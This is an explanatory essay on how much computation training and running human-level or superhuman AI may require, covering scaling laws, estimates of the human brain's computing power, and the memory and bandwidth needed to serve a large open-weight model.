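# How Much Compute Human-Level and Superhuman AI May Require

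## What is being estimated, and in what units?

Researchers who study the compute requirements of AI try to estimate how much compute it takes to train a system of a given ability, and how much it then takes to run one. The most concrete form of the question is how many human-level workers a given stock of AI chips could run, and how many clearly superhuman ones. The essay *Counting AGIs* defines an AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system that can do virtually anything a human professional can. It estimates how many AGIs could run at once by dividing the available compute by the compute that one AGI needs while it works.

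In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that in autumn 2025 OpenAI was running its models on the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. Those chips could do about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations a day, enough for GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, to produce between 10 trillion and 100 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write). Epoch AI divided this output by the number of tokens needed to match one person's working day. This gave a central estimate of 7 million digital workers, on tasks the model could already do, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Dividing the daily number of operations by a common estimate of how many a human brain does in a day gave about 100,000 workers instead.

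Only forecasts exist for clearly superhuman workers. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of AI development, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its compute to run about a million superintelligent copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a human.

Forecasters care about such numbers because the effect of human-level AI on the economy depends on how many copies can run. A hundred million AI workers, each as productive as a typical American, would enlarge a US full-time workforce of 135 million by about three-quarters, while a few thousand would change little. Regulators need to know which hardware to watch. A government can find and license a cluster of thousands of high-end chips, but it cannot do the same for every gaming PC, and *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) puts the chance that one gaming PC would eventually be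 enough for human-level AI at 75%. The amount of compute required also affects how much warning there will be. If the first human-level system fills the largest data centre, the population can grow only as fast as new chips or better algorithms arrive. If it needs little compute to run, existing chips could run millions of copies almost at once, which researchers call a compute overhang.

Estimates differ even on which chips to count. *Counting AGIs* mostly assumes that a developer will run its AGIs on the cluster that trained them. One commenter objected that such a developer could outbid every other customer for rented compute, and that a leaked model would soon be running everywhere. On this view, the relevant stock is most of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* starts from that wider stock.

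### The units

"Compute" can mean a quantity or a rate. *Transformative AI and Compute* compares the quantity to the distance of a trip, whose duration depends on the vehicle. Quantity is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Rate is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI imply about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s of useful work per H100-equivalent. The chips' rated speed is several times higher, but Epoch AI assumed that they reach only 5% to 30% of it when running models.

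The numbers span such a wide range that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI's fleet grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025, a factor of about 17, or 1.2 orders of magnitude.

A model consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. *GLM-5* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes a model with 744 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active for any one token. A token is on average about three-quarters of an English word. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues converted a collection of 16.2 billion words into 22.9 billion tokens, slightly more than the usual ratio implies.

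Training compute is the total a developer uses once to produce a model, and inference compute is the amount used each time someone runs the finished model. The formulas below give roughly 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for training GLM-5 and roughly 8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP for each token it processes.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from improved algorithms, measured against a fixed earlier method. If researchers find a way to reach the same result with a third of the FLOP, a training run of 10²⁵ physical FLOP counts as 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses a threefold gain per year in its projections.

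### What a token costs

Running a model with N active parameters takes about 2N FLOP per token, and training it on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP.

The 2 comes from the arithmetic inside a neural network. Each parameter multiplies one input, and the network adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. During training, the computer must also work backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change. This backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward one because, as *CWM* (2025) explains, the computer has to calculate the effects of changes in both the parameters and the inputs. Two operations forward and four backward make six per parameter for every training token.

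Kaplan and colleagues, who brought these approximations into general use, knew that they omit the work of comparing each token with the earlier ones in its context, the text the model has in view. That work grows with the length of the text. In their full formula for a standard dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token, the extra work equals 2N times the context length, divided by twelve times the model's width (how many numbers it uses to represent each token). They trained with contexts of 1,024 tokens, where the extra term hardly matters for a large model. In a model 10,000 wide, it would double the compute per token at a context of 120,000 tokens, a length that current models handle routinely. Developers have since found ways to reduce this work, and GLM-5 uses one of them, but for long documents 2N remains closer to a minimum than to an average.

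The formulas alone do not fix how running cost grows with training compute, since a developer can spend a given budget on a large model and little text or on a small model and much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for the best split. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and in one of three analyses fitted the pretraining loss L (the model's average error in predicting the next token) with the formula

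L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the error that would remain even for an ideal model, the second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training text grows. If the budget C = 6ND is fixed, multiplying N by any factor means dividing D by the same factor. The best split satisfies αA/N^α = βB/D^β, because at that point a small shift in either direction does not reduce the error. The two fitted exponents were nearly equal, and if they were exactly equal, the best ratio of D to N would be the same for every budget. That ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter.

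The square-root rule follows from training a model with N parameters on D = 20N tokens. Training compute C is then 6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOP, so N grows with the square root of C, and so does the compute needed to run the model, which is 2N FLOP per token. A hundred times the training compute gives a model that needs only ten times as much compute per token.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the result by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks while using a quarter of the compute per token. Their three analyses found that N grows as C to the power 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so a hundredfold increase in training compute raises the compute per token by a factor of 8 to 10. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier found an exponent of 0.73, which would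 raise it by a factor of 29. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of the difference to Kaplan and colleagues' use of the same training schedule for every run, which made short runs perform worse than they could have. *Power Lines* (2025) reports that later replications have come close to the 2022 result.

The rule affects estimates of how many copies of an AI could run at once. *Counting AGIs* describes a calculation in which Tom Davidson, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, used the 20-to-1 ratio to guess that GPT-4 had about 500 billion parameters, which implies 10¹² FLOP per token. A cluster able to train such a model in 115 days runs at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, so it could produce 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies writing ten tokens a second each. Davidson then assumed that each new generation would have ten times the parameters and ten times the data. Training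 compute would then rise a hundredfold per generation but compute per token only tenfold, so the cluster that trained each new model could run ten times as many copies as in the previous generation, first 3 million and then 30 million.

### How current models depart from the rule

Few developers now follow the 2022 recipe, partly because of sparse design. GLM-5, for example, contains 256 groups of parameters, known as experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. It therefore uses about 5% of its 744 billion parameters to process any one token, although all of them must be held in memory.

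Developers also train small models for much longer than the recipe recommends, because a company that will serve a model to millions of people saves more by running a smaller model than it spends on the extra training. Meta trained Llama-2 7B on about 290 tokens per parameter. It trained the later LLaMA-3 8B on roughly 1,900, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) collected the published figures for 257 base models and found a median of 1,040 among dense models with 1 to 10 billion parameters, 52 times the Chinchilla ratio. Training this long may make sense even without a mass market, since *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) argues that it is worthwhile whenever the user will let the model make many attempts at each task.

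For a given amount of training compute, raising the ratio of tokens to parameters by some factor shrinks the model by the square root of that factor. GLM-5 was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, or about 710 per active parameter. A dense model trained with the same compute at 20 tokens per parameter would have had about 240 billion parameters and needed six times as much compute per token to run. The two models would not be equally good, so this compares only the compute needed to run them. If developers held the new ratio steady, running compute per token would still grow with the square root of training compute, but from a lower starting point. While the ratio keeps rising, running compute per token grows more slowly.

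Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", further weakens the link between a model's running cost and the compute used to develop it. A discussion under *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, an essay arguing that each tenfold increase in compute adds a fixed amount of ability, gives two reasons why students do better than their size suggests. The developer can choose training material that concentrates on the skills customers want. The student can also learn more from each example, because it learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, while ordinary training text supplies only the token that came next. Since the student's running cost reflects little of the compute that went into the teacher, anyone who infers training compute from the price or size of a distilled model will guess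 too low.

### Levels of ability, speed and number of copies

A subhuman system performs worse than a skilled professional in the relevant field, and a human-level system performs about as well as one. A slightly superhuman system beats the best living person, but might not beat the best person from a larger population. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, illustrates this with a search for the best person in a profession across ten Earths instead of one. A clearly superhuman system is so far ahead that no human expert, however selected, could match it. Redwood Research judges that Go has reached this stage, because the best Go program that anyone could build today would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths.

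These levels apply to each field separately. A model can be clearly superhuman at recalling facts and subhuman at judging a photograph. Genewein and colleagues expect that the first system to reach human level in every field will already be superhuman at many things.

Authors also set very different thresholds, which makes their hardware estimates hard to compare. Genewein and colleagues define human-level as matching the median person on most cognitive tasks. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* defines it as matching John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century. Genewein and colleagues reserve "superintelligence" for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years, and takes perhaps a tenth of the time.

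Speed, number of copies and quality of thought are separate dimensions. Redwood Research guesses that when AI first fully automates AI research, a company could run 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed. Multiplying the two gives the labour of a million researchers. The factor of 50 combines about 3 for working around the clock, 5 for faster thinking, 2 for better coordination and 2 for switching to cheaper, faster models where they suffice. Epoch AI's figure of 7 million workers already multiplies copies by speed, so the comparable figure for the AI 2027 forecast is 50 million, not one million.

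An operator can trade copies for speed to some extent, because the same chips can run many slow instances or fewer fast ones. Quality is harder to gain this way. A million competent researchers can test more ideas than one outstanding researcher, but they may all miss the idea that the outstanding one would have had. Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence allows a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances working in parallel, so a large enough collective of fast human-level copies might qualify even if no copy in it could outthink the best human expert.

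## How much computing does a human brain do?

Until recently, the human brain was the only system that could do a skilled professional's cognitive work, so researchers looked to it for evidence of how much computation such work takes. Since the 1980s, they have tried to express its activity in operations per second, and the earliest used their estimates to forecast when affordable computers would match the brain.

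### The first forecasts

The roboticist Hans Moravec based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, the thin layer of neural tissue at the back of the eye, because he could compare it with computer programs that did similar work. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec 1998) describes a million nerve fibres leaving the retina, each signalling edges and movement in one patch of the image about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each such detection, so matching the retina would take about a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec multiplied by 100,000 to get 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

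Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) used past trends to forecast that cheap machines would have the necessary power in the 2020s. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls an earlier forecast that used the same retina figure but scaled it up by the number of neurons. That gave 10¹³ operations per second, which he expected a $10,000 computer to reach by about 2020 or 2030.

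Moravec also checked his figure against chess. In *When will computer hardware*, he rated Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, at the equivalent of 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support for his estimate, since nobody had measured that fraction.

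In 1999 Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, multiplied 100 trillion connections between neurons by 200 calculations per second each, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second for the whole brain. In 2005 he also scaled up from computer models of parts of the brain. A model of how people locate sounds gave 10¹⁴ for the whole brain, and a simulation of part of the cerebellum gave 10¹⁵. He allowed up to 10¹⁹ for a simulation detailed enough to reproduce someone's personality. Carlsmith (2020) collected these figures in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*

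The hardware Moravec predicted arrived on time. By 2020 a single Nvidia V100 chip, at about $10,000, could perform about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, ten times what he had forecast for that price. But nobody had software that would make a V100 do what a person does, and the lack of such software is the standard objection to forecasting AI from hardware alone. Moravec and Kurzweil had both anticipated this objection. Moravec answered that a lack of computing power was holding AI back, and Kurzweil devoted a chapter to where the software would come from.

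### Counting operations at synapses

Joe Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know when AI might be able to do what people can do. Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts. He used four methods and gave the most weight to the one that models the brain's mechanisms in just enough detail to reproduce what people can do.

The brain has about 100 billion neurons. They signal to one another with brief electrical pulses, called spikes, which pass from neuron to neuron at junctions called synapses. An arriving spike makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire, by an amount known as the synapse's weight. In the simplest model, a computer reproduces this by adding the weight to a number that stands for the receiving neuron's voltage. That takes one FLOP, and only when a spike arrives. The total is then

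FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per spike

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

Many older estimates assumed around 100 spikes a second. Carlsmith thought this far too high, mainly because of the energy it would require. Lennie (2003) calculated that even an average of 1.8 spikes a second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. The upper figure of 100 FLOP per spike allows for details that a single addition omits. For example, a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and Sarpeshkar (2010) allotted 40 FLOP to that.

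A model must also calculate when each neuron fires. The brain has thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but the computer may have to update each neuron a thousand or more times a second, whether or not a spike has arrived. Simple neuron models take 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the flow of different ions through the cell's membrane, takes about a million. For 100 billion neurons, the total is roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is within Carlsmith's range for synapses.

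He was less sure about learning, but many learning processes are slow, and various models of learning fit within the same range. He also expected the brain's other signals, such as chemicals that spread through the tissue, to add little to the compute required, because they are slower or less precise than spikes.

Some of these choices could shift the answer by several orders of magnitude. A simulation that had to update every synapse each millisecond would make 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second, each requiring at least one FLOP. In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial network to predict the behaviour of a detailed model of one cortical neuron. Running one such network for every neuron in the brain would take about 10²¹ FLOP/s. The figure could also be lower, because neurons are noisy and partly redundant, so a model may not need to represent every one. Evolution was also limited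 to slow components and a tight energy budget, and engineers might do better. Carlsmith found the arguments for lower numbers more convincing.

A working model of even a small nervous system would help show which details matter. Since 1986, biologists have had a wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. But the best simulations of the worm reproduce only specific behaviours, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

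### Three other ways to estimate it

Moravec's approach of scaling up from one part of the brain gives very different answers depending on the model of that part. The retina detects edges and movement, but it also anticipates motion and adapts to changes in light. In a shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith estimates that recent neural networks that predict the retina's output would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. The brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether size is measured by volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Scaling up by that range gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain from Moravec's retina figure and 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s from the neural networks.

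Estimates based on the visual cortex, which processes input from the eyes, are lower. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 takes about 10⁹ FLOP to classify a picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that speed takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. The visual cortex contains 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, so the whole brain would need only 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s if the network did everything the visual cortex does. But the visual cortex also helps with movement, prediction and learning, and the network makes mistakes that no person would. Carlsmith took the vision estimates as weak evidence that his main range was not much too low.

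Physics limits how many bits the brain can erase each second. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for at most 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. (Anders Sandberg, using a smaller minimum energy, had published a limit of 1.6 × 10²².) Converting this into a limit on FLOP/s requires assuming that a computer needs at most one FLOP to match what the brain does with one erasure. Carlsmith did not consider the argument conclusive, but doubted that matching the brain takes more FLOP/s than this limit. The brain probably operates far below it, since it uses much of its energy to move signals, which erases no bits.

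A fourth method estimates the brain's computing from its internal communication. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) compares how quickly brains and computers pass signals between their parts, then assumes that brains have the same ratio of arithmetic to communication as existing computers. This gives 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith had not checked this estimate and gave it little weight. AI Impacts used it to return to Moravec's question of price. A person costs very roughly $100 an hour, or $2.6 million over the three years that a computer typically lasts. In its last update, in 2020, AI Impacts gave a 30% chance that hardware as powerful as a brain was already available at that price, and a further 45% chance that it would be by 2040.

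### What counts as enough

Carlsmith concluded that a computer running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could, more likely than not, match the human brain's performance on tasks if it had the right software. He thought there was an under 10% chance that AI would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. These are his personal judgements. He stresses that neuroscientists have no consensus, and he warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers. Epoch AI's brain-based figure of about 100,000 digital workers corresponds to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain.

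Carlsmith compares his task to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. By studying the steel bridge, you might learn that 100,000 bricks would certainly be enough, but not whether 20,000 would do, because it is only one design. You would also still have to design the brick bridge. Similarly, a sound estimate of the brain's computing shows that some program could match a person with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but not whether current methods will ever find that program. An AI system that needed a thousand times as much compute, or a thousandth as much, would not refute the estimate.

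Some tasks clearly need much less computing than the human brain does. Programs already play chess better than any human, using a network that *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* estimates at under 50 million parameters. By comparison, a honeybee has about a billion synapses. But Paul Christiano, who advised Carlsmith, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If so, estimates of the brain's computing would be better evidence of the minimum required.

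Carlsmith also assumed a computer with ample memory that can fetch data as quickly as it can calculate. Real chips often fetch data more slowly than they calculate, and the sharpest disagreement about his numbers concerns this limitation.

### One gaming card?

Steven Byrnes thinks that even 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is too high (*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*). He argues that the brain has closer to 10¹⁴ synapses than 10¹⁵, because only some types of neuron have thousands of synapses each, and that the average firing rate is closer to 0.1 spikes per second than 1. With one FLOP per spike, this gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

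Byrnes would then divide by perhaps another 100, a factor he admits he doesn't justify. Carlsmith's method estimates the compute needed to simulate neurons, but a programmer who understood what the neurons compute could write that computation directly. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them, which takes vastly longer. In December 2025 Byrnes added an example from video games. A program that faithfully imitated the Super Nintendo, a 1990 console running at 3 megahertz, had trouble running at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, while less exact imitations had played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. He therefore calls 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, is rated slightly below that, at 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

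A single card must also hold the system's knowledge. Byrnes guessed that at least a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, mainly stores knowledge of the kind language models contain, from grammar to celebrity gossip. He supposed that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would compress to about 100 gigabytes and still contain a hundred times as much of this knowledge as any person. That implies about one gigabyte for a tenth of the cortex, and 10 gigabytes, or roughly 100 billion bits, for all of it. Someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would store about the same amount. The RTX 4090 can read 1,000 gigabytes a second from its memory, so it could read all 10 gigabytes 100 times a second.

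This comes to about a thousandth of a bit per synapse, which is surprisingly little. Measurements by Bartol and colleagues (2015) suggest that a synapse can hold at least 4.7 bits, which would give the brain 60 to 600 terabytes of storage. Byrnes replies that synapses do calculations as well as store information, so a fact used in a thousand calculations might need a thousand synapses. In the visual cortex, for example, many small patches probably each have to learn separately how to detect an edge.

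Byrnes corrected the memory estimate in June 2024, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Storing the text alone would take about three gigabytes, possibly much more, so he raised his upper limit to 100 gigabytes. He also conceded that he had confused the information a brain has stored with the capacity it needs in order to learn. A learner may have to keep track of a huge number of unlikely hypotheses in case evidence for one of them builds up. He expects an AI at work to need this spare capacity less than 1% of the time.

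Neither correction changed his odds of 75% for a 2023 gaming PC, or 85% for one sold in 2033 that runs at a fifth of human speed or faster. The first correction may deserve more weight than he gave it. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, which would be too little to hold the knowledge if the true figure is anywhere near the new limit. His odds also assume that researchers have about three years to improve the software once they know how to build such a system. He worries most that they might miss some principle that lets the brain do with several orders of magnitude less computing, and make up for it with more hardware. In early 2023, the median estimate for human-level AI among 108 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 3,000 times his bound.

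### Sparse brains and dense chips

One commenter accepted Byrnes's count of spikes but denied that a graphics card could process them at its rated speed. The card reaches that speed only when it multiplies dense matrices, which are large tables of numbers with few zeros. The brain's wiring is sparse: most possible connections between neurons do not exist. To treat it as a dense matrix, the card would have to fill the gaps with zeros and process those too. That turns 10¹⁴ connections into 10¹⁵ matrix entries, and processing them all about 100 times a second would take 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

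The commenter also found that a single card could not fetch data from memory fast enough to run a mind. A card that handles many inputs together can use each number it fetches many times, but a single mind has only one train of thought to process, so the card must fetch about one byte for every operation. At 10¹⁴ operations a second, this is a hundred times more than an RTX 4090 can fetch, so one mind would need about 100 cards. Another commenter, assuming that every connection updates a thousand times a second, found that 17 H100s had enough rated speed to run a brain. But storing one byte per connection would take 68 terabytes, the memory of about 850 H100s.

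If the brain holds only 10 gigabytes of information, the card should have much less to fetch. The first commenter answered that fast circuits are usually large. Compressed knowledge takes up less space, but the computer must then use nearly all of it at every step, as a dense language model does. On this view, the brain's many synapses reduce the computation it needs, and a compact copy would need more FLOP.

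Byrnes thinks that in that case the brain ought to get more thinking out of each operation than GPT-3, but he finds the opposite. If the cortex performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and a tenth of it handles language and concepts, a thought lasting 0.3 seconds takes 3 × 10¹² FLOP. He estimates that a forward and backward pass through GPT-3 takes 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP, a tenth as much. The formulas in the previous section give about 10¹² FLOP for GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, which cuts GPT-3's advantage to a factor of three. The commenter calculated that the two were roughly equal, and he pointed out that GPT-3 had learned from at least a hundred times as much text. These comparisons all assume that one pass through GPT-3 accomplishes about as much as a human thought, which nobody has shown.

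Simulations of the whole brain support the commenter for programs that copy the brain's wiring. In 2023 Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion simplified neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics chips, and the simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that memory and the links between chips now limit such simulations more than arithmetic does. The gap is widening, since every two years peak chip speed has roughly tripled while memory bandwidth has grown by a factor of only 1.6. Updating a synapse only when a spike arrives, as Carlsmith assumed, can cut the computation by a couple of orders of magnitude, but few simulations on graphics chips do this. None of this refutes Byrnes, who expects programmers to write something that does not copy the wiring.

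A hundred cards is still a tiny share of what one large AI company runs, so the company could run many copies either way. The difference matters more to regulators worried about what gaming PCs could run.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Two recent papers build on Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so they add no independent evidence for it. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses the figure unchanged. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, raises it by one to two orders of magnitude on the ground that the brain is highly efficient. This gives 10²⁴ FLOP a year, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, with two orders of magnitude of uncertainty on either side. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) settles on 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, in a range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, and treats it as a convenient unit because the question "has no canonical answer". For memory it uses 10¹⁵ bytes, 100,000 times Byrnes's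 original estimate.

*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a much higher range, 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.72 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. It assumes that each spike takes 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP and that all 86 billion neurons fire as fast as they physically can, 1,000 to 2,000 times a second. With Carlsmith's average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, the same calculation would give about 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether to use neurons' maximum firing rate or their average.

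The widest range of estimates comes from people who want to copy a brain faithfully. In 2008 Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated how much computing this would take at different levels of biological detail. Their estimates ran from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s, and Zanichelli and colleagues still cite that range because biologists do not yet know how much detail a faithful copy needs. An AI that only has to do a person's work can probably ignore most of this detail.

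### A lifetime of learning

These figures are for running a brain, which corresponds to inference compute. The nearest equivalent of training compute is the total a brain uses while a person grows up and learns. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds (about 32 years), that total is 10²⁴ FLOP. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes this estimate from Ajeya Cotra, who studied AI timelines at Open Philanthropy. At Byrnes's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the total would be 10²³ FLOP.

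Training GLM-5 took about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about seven human lifetimes of brain computation by Cotra's figure. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes language models as very roughly 100,000 times less efficient learners than people. It gets that factor by assuming that a model trained on 10²⁹ FLOP would match a human, then dividing by 10²⁴. The factor is therefore no more reliable than the guess about how much training a human-level model needs.

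The lifetime figure also leaves out whatever evolution built into the brain before birth. Some researchers think evolution supplied so much fine-tuned machinery that AI will remain less efficient than the brain for a long time. Byrnes thinks a small team of programmers could reproduce the important parts by trial and error.

He also finds it puzzling that the ratio of training computation to later use is so much lower for humans than for AI. Raising a newborn to be a competent engineer of 20 takes about 20 times the computation that the engineer's brain then performs in a year of work. For AI, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, put the same ratio at several hundred million. One explanation is that people don't live long enough to train their brains fully. If the Chinchilla rule applied to brains, a brain of human size would learn best from about 10,000 times more data than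 it receives in a lifetime, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Byrnes sees some truth in this but doubts that it explains most of the difference, partly because people's skills tend to level off well before the end of their lives, and partly because he thinks the cortex learns too differently from a language model for the rule to apply.

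## How much hardware does it take to run today's models at a human pace?

The brain estimates describe a system that nobody knows how to build, but anyone can work out the hardware needed to run an existing language model if the developer has published the model's size. This is easiest for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

Zhipu AI announced one of the strongest, GLM-5.3, in August 2026. LM Studio's *GLM-5.3*, a page from a maker of software for running models, lists it at 753 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active for any one token. These figures are consistent with the published design. According to SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3*, from a research firm that tests AI hardware, 75 of the model's 78 layers each contain 256 experts, of which a token uses eight, plus a shared expert that every token uses. Each expert has about 38 million parameters, so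 a token uses about 25 billion parameters in the experts and another 15 billion elsewhere. The total of 753 billion is 9 billion higher than the figure for GLM-5, a difference roughly the size of an extra layer that predicts several tokens ahead.

GLM-5.3 takes 8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, counting two operations per active parameter. Writing 50 tokens a second takes 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s, or 0.4% of Nvidia's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s rating for an H100.

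Fifty tokens a second is faster than anyone reads or writes. *Counting AGIs* cites averages of 52 words a minute for typing and 238 for reading, and the reading speed is about five tokens a second. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put a person's inner monologue at 100 tokens a minute, or under two a second. Davidson deliberately guessed high, at ten tokens a second, for everything a person writes, says and thinks in words. But 50 is close to what customers get. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* gives 62 tokens a second for Kimi K3, a larger model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

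Storing the parameters takes far more hardware than doing the arithmetic. Zhipu AI's download page, *GLM-5.3*, lists the model in an 8-bit format, with one byte per parameter and 753 gigabytes in all. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so ten are just enough. The chips must hold every expert, because the next token may need any of them. AI 2027 gives the cost of owning an H100 as $40,000, so ten cost $400,000, although one copy of the model running at a human pace needs less than a hundredth of one chip's computing capacity. Four of Nvidia's newer B200s, with 192 gigabytes each, would also be enough.

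An operator can avoid this minimum by keeping the parameters in a computer's ordinary memory and sending them to the chip as needed. But at 16 gigabytes a second, a typical speed for such a connection a few years ago, the 40 gigabytes needed for each token take 2.5 seconds to arrive.

### Bandwidth and batching

Even when all the parameters fit in the chips' own memory, the chips must read 40 gigabytes from it to generate each token. An H100 can read about 3.6 terabytes a second. If ten H100s hold successive layers and work in turn, each token takes at least 11 milliseconds, which limits the model to 90 tokens a second. At that speed, the chips use less than 0.1% of their combined arithmetic capacity. If all ten work on every layer together, the limit rises to 900 tokens a second, but the chips lose time exchanging results.

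One copy of GLM-5.3 writing 50 tokens a second needs 5% of an RTX 4090's arithmetic capacity, but twice its memory bandwidth and 31 times its memory. The bandwidth shortfall supports the commenter who told Byrnes that one graphics card could not fetch data fast enough to run a mind, at least if the mind is built like GLM-5.3.

Operators use the idle arithmetic capacity by batching, or running many copies in step so that they share each fetched parameter. Each copy performs two operations with every parameter. An H100 can do about 560 operations on 8-bit numbers in the time it takes to fetch one byte, so about 280 copies of a dense model can share each fetch before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. A sparse model needs a larger batch to reach that point, because different copies use different experts. With a few hundred copies, nearly every expert is used at every step. The chips must then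 fetch all 753 gigabytes, while each expert serves only about one copy in 32.

Each copy also needs its own memory, because the model stores numbers for every token in the copy's context. According to the dimensions SemiAnalysis lists, GLM-5.3 stores 576 numbers per token in each layer. At one byte per number, that is about 45 kilobytes per token across all layers, or 0.9 gigabytes for a context of 20,000 tokens.

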